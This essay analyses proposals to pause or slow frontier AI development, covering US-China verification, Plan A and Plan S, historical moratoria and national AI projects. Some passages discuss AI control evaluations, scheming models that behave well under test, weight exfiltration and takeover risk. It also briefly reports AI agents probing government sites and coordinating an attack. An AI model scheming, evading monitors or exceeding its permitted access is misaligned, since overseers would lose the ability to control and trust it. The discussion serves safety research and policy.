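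Companies and critics therefore largely agree that a government should set the limit. In September, however, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Some states have been more willing to act. California passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, and Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California's laws could help supply credible inspectors for an agreement. The order Florida wants would carry a real penalty, but it would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep developing new models.

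## When the United States and China agree to a pause

If Congress capped AI research at every American company, it would reduce the risk of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, but not the risk of DeepSeek doing so. American companies could therefore accept a joint delay only as long as their lead over Chinese companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the United States might be able to pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

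A pause that included China would remove that limit. Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest country to need a couple of years to catch up, and they would bring that country into the agreement too. A developer would still pay for oversight and sell older models for longer, but no law-abiding rival could overtake it during the pause.

Each government would still have to worry that the other might cheat. Suppose one side would take six months to notice a secret project to build an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, and three more to react. It could stop a project that needs twelve months, but not one that needs eight. A government that expects to find out too late has a reason to cheat first, so slow detection can cause an agreement to collapse even if both sides would like to keep it.

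### How each side could check the other

Each government would begin by declaring where its AI chips are, which is practical because frontier AI requires so many chips in one place. In a summer 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress.

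Others can check a declaration, which proves little by itself, against sales records and satellite images. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official accounts of two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with satellite images and finds that the accounts did not always match the activity on the ground.

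Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would have to enter the data centres, mainly to find out whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access at first and rely more on tamper-resistant devices later. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the Kokotajlo interview, estimate that the monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars initially and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with a frontier developer's budget. The harder problem is building devices that a hostile government can't fool. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, recommends having a team of professional attackers test the devices and publish every failure.

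The last task is to look for undeclared chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures suggested, a secret project with the other 1.5% of a country's chips would work about an eighth as fast as one using all of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that the secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

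Investigators could also watch for unexplained electricity use, protect whistleblowers and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so tracking what they work on would be feasible.

Chip smuggling makes all of this harder. Kokotajlo points out that China may not know where the chips smuggled into the country are, in which case it couldn't prove its innocence even if it wanted to. He therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

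Sceptics worry that a small secret project might quickly build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) during a pause. Kokotajlo replies that if 100,000 chips in a basement could do this within two years, today's giant data centres could do it in months. His argument is a good reason to fear the present race, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to check.

### Plan A and Plan S

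Two proposals describe such an agreement in detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around the deal it recommends, which it calls Plan A. It calls the alternative of shutting down frontier development Plan S, and the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a detailed version of Plan S.

| | Plan A | Plan S, in the institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
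| What stops | At first all new training, later only training above a capability ceiling | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What continues | Use of AI, and training below the ceiling | Use of existing AI, smaller training runs, specialised AI such as self-driving cars |
| For how long | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
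| Who checks | Both countries' auditors, and anyone who reads the published research | A technical body under a US–China council, and each country's intelligence services |
| What follows a breach | Diplomatic pressure, and as a last resort the destruction of new data centres | Sanctions, and then stronger measures to disrupt the project |

In Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a worldwide halt to training while the two sides negotiate the details. Companies then resume training in inspected data centres and publish how they train their models. Both governments raise the capability ceiling together and, in the mid-2030s, hold it at about the level of the best human experts.

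The institute's draft limits training by *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not legally train an equally capable model from scratch in the same way. The draft also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

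Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but without a ban, a limit on computing power would soon fail. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without being monitored.

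Kokotajlo is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks that even Plan A would carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers Plan A because it would make faster progress on the underlying problems, so the deal wouldn't have to last forever. He worries that any international deal might break down, perhaps when a new president takes office. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after about three years. Scher and colleagues would still plan for a long halt, because governments can end one early if alignment turns out to be easy, whereas a five-year pause might be too short.

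### What happens if someone breaks the deal

Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the resulting danger from Plan A's own estimates. In these, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Although the agreement gives inspectors years of extra time at the start, they might have only hours to detect a violation by the end.

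One proposal is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. Attacking data centres there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia.

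Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it would have to accept losing its own data centres to destroy the American ones. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from punishing the cheating, whereas with nuclear weapons it discourages the first attack.

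Kokotajlo wants the punishment to be so costly that no country would use it in a quarrel over tariffs, but he expects a country would still use it against a more frightening danger. That may be true of blatant cheating, but it is harder to believe when the evidence is ambiguous and a government has days to decide whether to wreck its own economy. The threat of punishment is also most credible in the early years, when little depends on the new data centres, but it is most needed in the later years.

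The institute's draft has some of the same weakness because it lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out of the agreement quickly, while one that had to rebuild its chip industry first might need ten years or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

Governments would also have to decide what counts as a breach. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking procedures for this. Kokotajlo expects the two governments to bargain over each case, and his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. The institute's draft does assign the decision to a council, though the council's two founding members could easily deadlock.

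Even if the United States and China face the same danger, they can still disagree about which of them gains from a deal, as Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A lets Chinese companies read American research and catch up, which would attract Beijing but might be unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better inspections can't resolve that disagreement.

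### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests through separate promises, without a treaty or agreed inspections. By then, radioactive fallout from the tests had alarmed people around the world. In March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain carried out more tests first. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts, backed by inspections, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

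The monitoring network was never built, so each side used its own instruments to judge whether the other was complying. Aircraft collected radioactive dust, and seismographs recorded tremors. These methods worked well for large explosions in the open air but poorly for small ones underground, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. In the treaty talks, the Americans asked for about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, because it regarded inspections as a cover for spying. The United States started a research programme called Project Vela to improve detection, and Amodo cites it as a model for AI. The definition of a test also caused trouble, because American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields that they decided didn't count as tests.

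Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to test again, but it did not do so. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It had prepared during the moratorium, and it carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States conducted a small underground test within two weeks but took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. Nuclear powers tested more bombs in 1962 than in any other year.

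The nuclear testing moratorium lasted almost three years, longer than the extra time Amodei thinks developers need for alignment. It ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union, having prepared to move first, openly resumed testing, and no search for hidden projects would have stopped that. An AI pause would have the same weakness if a country kept its chips, staff and training plans ready. The Soviet head start didn't decide the Cold War, but a few months' head start with AI that improves itself might matter far more.

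In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which would have required inspections to monitor, and went on conducting them for decades. The three governments were willing to ban the tests they could monitor from outside. AI training is more like an underground test, because a satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is doing.

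### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement the two governments have announced so far limits AI training. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments that set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, the channel is useful but doesn't require anyone to slow down.

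Trump soon told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. He treats that lead as a reason to keep going, whereas a leader in the Armstrong model can give up some of its lead for more safety.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but Bessent mentioned no limit on developing AI and said American laboratories must keep their lead.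 The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Trump opposed global regulation at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

China's official warnings about AI have become stronger. Kokotajlo said in the summer that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control seriously and believed time was on their side. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the think tank Carnegie called this the strongest language on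 the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't establish what China would accept in negotiations, and China also has a competitive reason to want a slowdown because it is behind.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The United States and China can each veto any Security Council attempt to impose such a framework, and Trump had rejected global rules four days before Guterres's appeal.

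The dialogue could still help the two countries prepare for an agreement. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends also using the talks to prepare verification measures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research done now would make a later agreement cheaper and reduce the risk to each side's secrets.

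### Whether to seek a pause at all

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The diplomatic record so far supports him on feasibility. On desirability, he argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. A long pause would delay the resulting cures, and people would die waiting for them. If China secretly broke the agreement, the United States could also lose the lead that Amodei wants export controls to protect.

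The AI Futures Project thinks only an international deal can give developers enough time. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily. Kokotajlo says aligning superintelligence will certainly take more than three months and probably more than a year, and he isn't sure that ten years would be enough. Developers may have to stop several times and repeat training runs. A misaligned AI may also hide its misalignment until it is too late to fix. He also expects an alignment tax, and points out that a safeguard that uses more computing power also makes training take longer.

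The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the United States might gain most of that time by lengthening its lead. If alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and the choice is between a deal with China and building superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Neither side has strong evidence for its estimate. The AI Futures Project's plan would do less damage if its estimate were wrong, provided the deal held, because governments could raise the ceiling sooner.

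Kokotajlo and Amodei are closer on what to do first. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China, partly because slowing them would also slow the Chinese developers that copy them. Amodei's plan also leaves authoritarian governments until last. Amodei would ask China to slow down and Kokotajlo would ask it to pause, but in either case neither country could rely much on the other's promise unless it could count the other's chips and inspect its data centres.

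## Whether the time gained would go to oversight

Inspectors who count chips can confirm that a developer has stopped training, but not that anyone is using the time to work on oversight. A pause removes one reason to skip expensive checks, but somebody still has to invent the checks, pay for them and build them into the next round of training.

For the time gained from a pause to improve oversight, developers have to move people and computing power to safety work, and that work has to produce usable methods. They then have to adopt those methods and keep using them after the pause, when they are racing again.

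### Moving people and computing power

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has begun moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work during its six-week delay. These employees came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), so Anthropic is giving up some progress on capabilities.

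A delay doesn't force a company to spend the time gained on oversight. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant trick. The staff transfers are evidence against this suspicion, but Anthropic has not published the computing power figures that would settle the question.

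Computing power may be harder to move. If the company in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure moved a quarter of the computing power it uses for capabilities research to its other research, that other research would have five times as much as before. A pause that covers only the largest training runs wouldn't require the company to move any of it.

### What researchers could learn in a year or two

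Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so he now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

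The events of 2026 support his view that current models are valuable to study. Researchers could not have learned from any 2023 model how hundreds of agents coordinate an attack through a message board while others refuse to join. But next year's models will be even more informative, so a developer could use the same reasoning to put off a pause every year.

The waiting period Amodei proposes also wouldn't delay superintelligence by a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that waiting 60 days after each new model delays superintelligence by about four months, while Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait almost six months after each model to gain one year.

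The AI Futures Project, which wants many years of slowdown, doesn't expect anyone to work out in a year or two, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even allowing for what Lifland calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. His colleague Kokotajlo thinks people would probably need more than a decade without AI, but that a few years might be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

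Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Even if the risk of catastrophe fell from 20% to 5% (invented figures), the AI Futures Project would not want to go ahead. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", so the two sides also disagree about how hard the problem is.

The value of the time gained depends a lot on how much AI speeds up safety research. The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap roughly estimates this as the speed-up in capabilities labour raised to the power of 0.6. If AI makes capabilities work 3 times as fast, safety work becomes about 1.9 times as fast, and a 15-fold speed-up in capabilities work gives about a 5-fold speed-up in safety work. Safety work lags because it is harder to check. The roadmap puts the average safety speed-up over that range at about three, so a two-year pause would produce roughly as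 much safety research as six years without AI help. That would be ample if Amodei is right about how difficult alignment is, but probably too little if Kokotajlo is right.

### The Plan A alignment roadmap

Plan A gives the most detailed account of how developers might use a long slowdown. The AI Futures Project complains that the industry, by contrast, expects to work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The table is based on the description in Astral Codex Ten.

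| Phase | Models | Main research | What developers must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising ceiling, early 2030s | Each new generation, up to the level of top human experts | Keeping models under control even if they are misaligned | Models at this level can't escape or cause a disaster, even if they try |
| Start of the pause, mid-2030s | Top-expert models that may be misaligned | Making them honest enough to help with alignment | They do good alignment research and don't fake it |
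| Rest of the pause | Very large numbers of these more trustworthy models | AI designs that people can prove things about, and which values to give them | Near certainty that the AIs are fully aligned |
| Handover, around 2040 | Fully aligned AIs, with the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons | Alignment of systems far more capable than people | The method will provably work for superintelligence |

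In the first phase, developers don't have to assume that their models are aligned. They keep the models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the models and report anything suspicious to people. Developers also have less reason to adopt efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can read, so in this case a pause would make an alignment tax easier to accept.

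The roadmap gives more detail on the research, though it was designed for a harder situation, in which a careful company has a lead of only one to twelve months. Researchers would start with *control evaluations*, which test whether a model trying to cause harm could get past the safeguards. These are fairly easy to run because they depend on the model's capabilities, not its goals.

The second phase is harder because a misaligned model might behave well when it detects that it is being tested, a form of deception called scheming. The roadmap's main answer is to create models that are misaligned in known ways and find out which methods detect or fix the problem. But a fix that works on a model trained to scheme may fail on one that learned to scheme by itself, because the two may differ.

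Researchers can learn much from ordinary tests of behaviour only after they rule out scheming. They also need to know whether a model does good work on questions whose answers are hard to check, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. One suggestion is to have the model design a rocket without test flights, then build the rocket and see whether it flies. Another is to see whether the model can rediscover unpublished research. Success on such tasks gives researchers some reason to trust the model on alignment questions that people can't check at all.

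In the third phase, the trusted models would do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Ideally they would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove to be aligned, or at least to accept correction.

Critics who would rather halt development doubt that top-expert models would help enough to justify the danger of building them. They argue that AI is good at programming and mathematics, but alignment research is short of new concepts. Regulators would also have to tell a good safety argument from a bad one each time the ceiling rises, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Lifland still prefers Plan A, because he puts the chance that a deal collapses or stops working within five years at 35 to 40%. If it collapsed after three years, developers that had kept training under supervision would have produced more alignment research than if they had halted.

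The roadmap says that for a company with a lead of only a few months, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, even if the company follows the plan. Companies that used the same methods during a long pause would have much better odds, but only because they could spend years on work that the company with a short lead would have to rush.

### Adopting the methods and keeping them

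Publishing a safety technique lets other companies adopt it, and Amodei counts on this in his "Race to the Top". Developers can practise a new method on existing models during a pause, but they can't test it on the next generation until they train one. Much of the adoption therefore has to happen when training restarts and every company is impatient to move ahead.

The size of the alignment tax matters most after that. The roadmap points out that if the tax is still high, competitors who are racing hard will reject an alignment solution even if a rival gives it to them. A developer would probably drop the 25 weeks of expert checks in the earlier example soon after the race resumed. If a better assistant cut the checks to two and a half weeks, the developer might keep doing them without a rule requiring it.

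If research can't lower the tax that far, governments or companies have to make the method a condition of restarting and keep enforcing it afterwards. OpenAI's conditions for restarting in 2026 concerned containment, and OpenAI mostly ended up with stronger containment.

### Whether a pause could make things worse

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, opposed a pause in AI development in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that alignment researchers make progress by trying ideas on real systems and seeing what fails, so a pause would deprive them of the systems they need. She also expected computing power to accumulate during a pause and AI development to move to countries with looser rules.

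Amodei agrees that her first objection held in 2023. In 2026, though, researchers are nowhere near finished studying the models they have. Nobody has reliably explained why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did in July, and studying that doesn't require a more capable model.

The progress stored up during a pause could be very large. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year, the invented rate used earlier, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by nine each year. If both continue through a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be equivalent to one 81 times as large as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have trained models of intermediate size and might have noticed problems in them.

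Governments could prevent such a leap by making developers restart gradually. If each run could use at most three times the effective compute of the one before, with tests in between, developers would need four steps to use up the 81-fold increase. But somebody would have to enforce the limit after the pause, when companies would most want it gone. Another option is to slow chip production too, which would cost the chip industry a great deal.

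Less progress might accumulate during a pause than these figures suggest. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, so they would probably buy fewer during a pause. They also need large experiments to find out which new ideas work, and a pause that covered those experiments would leave most of those ideas untested. A pause that covered only the final training runs would limit the build-up much less.

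Hardware and algorithms also keep improving outside the large companies. Astral Codex Ten warns that dangerous training might eventually be possible on the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could then no longer find all such training. During a pause, the world would also remain exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These are reasons to plan for a pause of years or decades rather than an indefinite one.

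Belrose's worry about less careful developers is a strong argument against a pause by one company or one country. Engineers who want to keep building could leave the companies that stopped and join ones that hadn't. It is a much weaker argument against a pause that covers everyone near the frontier, though that kind is the hardest to arrange.

It is harder to prevent companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, because genuine safety work can look the same. The roadmap recommends training AI to do better research on questions with no easily checked answer. It acknowledges that this is capabilities research and could speed up AI development, but argues that developers will need it before they can trust AI with alignment. A company could give that explanation sincerely or as cover, and an auditor might not be able to tell which.

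Plan A's requirement to publish research would make such cheating less worthwhile, since rivals would share the gains. But developers outside the agreement could read the published methods and apply them to models that anyone can download.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to step in if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

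No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's own schedule. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

Companies did make safety promises during those six months. In July, seven of them told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside testers. OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause also date from this period. The letter may have encouraged some of these promises, though nobody can say how much. The later history of the OpenAI and Anthropic promises gives little reason to think that a voluntary six-month pause would have led to costly oversight that outlasted it.

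### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Biologists have stopped work over safety fears. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The request was not legally binding, but scientists seem to have respected it.

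Working groups spent the next seven months sorting experiments by how dangerous they might be. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Researchers would do the riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, in weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, or both.

No suitable weakened bacteria existed yet. Some scientists at the meeting expected to have them within weeks, but Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama needed about a year to produce a strain that passed the tests. The strain couldn't build a cell wall without a chemical that laboratory staff had to supply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976 and made its grants conditional on following them.

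The moratorium therefore produced a classification of risks and an agreement on principles, while the new safety method came later. Biologists had a strong reason to develop the method because they couldn't do some of the experiments they wanted without it. A similar condition for AI might require developers to have a working way to check a model's research before they train a more capable model.

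NIH relaxed many of its rules starting in 1979, as evidence grew that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. In one study, researchers in a maximum-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The rules remain in place, and local biosafety committees still review many experiments.

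Berg's group had an easier task than anyone trying to pause AI. It asked scientists to halt two kinds of experiment in a small field where most of them depended on public grants. The commercial biotechnology industry had barely begun. Scientists competed to publish first, but a few months' delay would not have bankrupted a laboratory.

### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and bird flu, which made an existing dispute over such research more urgent. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later allowed about half of them to go ahead.

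Officials spent the next three years mainly deliberating. A federal advisory board held meetings, the National Academies organised two workshops, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments but couldn't reliably estimate the chance of an accident, because nobody had good enough data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Those data were still largely missing when the pause ended in December 2017.

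The main rule that outlasted the pause required an extra review by the Department of Health and Human Services before it funded work that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. In its first five years, the review covered only a handful of proposals. It did not apply to privately funded research, and most virus laboratories never had to change anything.

The virus pause lasted more than five times as long as the recombinant DNA pause but produced less costly safety work. In 1975, most scientists agreed that the research should continue, so they could concentrate on the conditions for doing it. The virologists and their critics still disagreed about whether some experiments should happen at all, but both sides could accept a new review committee. An AI pause could easily have the same result if governments spent it arguing over whether anyone should build superintelligence and left the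 methods of oversight for later.

In both cases, the American government could impose conditions because it paid for much of the research, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. To enforce similar conditions on them, a government would need to pass new laws or take charge of development itself.

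## When a government or a group of governments runs the project

A government that owned or directed a frontier AI project would decide how long to train a model, how thoroughly to check it and when to stop.

A government-run project wouldn't need revenue, so it could release a model late, or never, without worrying about customers. If it absorbed several companies, it could pool their computing power, and no domestic rival could overtake it while it ran its checks. Having fewer rivals makes the race safer in most of the models described earlier. The government could also require by law that any company left outside take the same precautions, and its intelligence services could help guard the model's weights.

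Public control also brings new problems. Officials may classify the work, which keeps outside researchers from criticising it. Presidents and generals set their own deadlines. A foreign government that would tolerate a rival company may see a state project as an attempt to build a weapon.

### Three kinds of public control

Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the companies and employs their researchers. Under state direction, the companies stay private but the government tells them what they may or must build, much as a defence ministry does with an aircraft manufacturer. In a multinational project, several states own or direct the developer together.

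| | Nationalisation | State direction | Multinational project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a training run | A government agency | The company, subject to orders or licences | A council of member states |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Investors, customers and government contracts | Member governments, perhaps with private investors |
| Pressure from customers | Little | Almost as much as now | Little, unless the project sells services |
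| Remaining rivals | Foreign projects | Foreign projects and usually other domestic companies | States outside the project |

A state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme probably couldn't outspend the AI industry, so it would have to take over the companies' chips. At their peaks, those programmes each cost 0.4% of American GDP, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion a year today. Anthropic alone raised most of that sum in its share sale.

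### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and doubted that the government would literally nationalise them. The government would treat the venture as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin, he thought.

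Aschenbrenner's main reason is security. He thinks no private company can keep out Chinese spies who have made stealing its models their top priority. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a state can provide. Without such security, he argues, an American developer's precautions hardly matter, because the thief decides how carefully to use the stolen model.

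He also wants a proper chain of command, because a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, constitutions and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but he writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which competing companies could do only by coordinating. He imagines officials deciding whether ambiguous alignment measurements justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for a situation that changes every week.

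The security argument is the strongest, because a developer can't use its lead to delay if spies can erase that lead overnight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a programme, says that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. But a government can guard companies it doesn't own. The safety argument is weaker, because a single project would be able to wait but officials might not choose to. In Aschenbrenner's own example, the news from the spies is a reason to hurry. He concedes that he isn't confident a government project would handle such choices competently, only that start-ups would do worse.

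### Katzke and Futerman's case against it

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as this kind of proposal does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It argues that racing for superintelligence is extremely dangerous under these assumptions, for three reasons.

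A superintelligence that could disable China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent would threaten that country's survival, giving it reason to start a war by attacking American data centres or chip factories before the project finished. China or Russia might hold back if it didn't understand the danger, but then the United States would have no rival to race. It might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, though the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. If it held back because it still expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

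Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead for safety checks has a serious problem. The lead must be large enough to leave time for the checks, but a large, visible lead makes an attack by a rival more likely. Better security also gives rivals more reason to bomb the project, because they can no longer steal its research.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI can give its owner a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grow so fast that nobody else keeps up, and that speed would also leave researchers the least time to develop new control methods. The third danger is that whoever ran a successful project would hold as much power over Americans as over foreigners, and would have acquired it quickly and in secret.

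Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their numerical example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Because this threshold is low, the verified agreement not to build that they recommend could work even with imperfect inspections.

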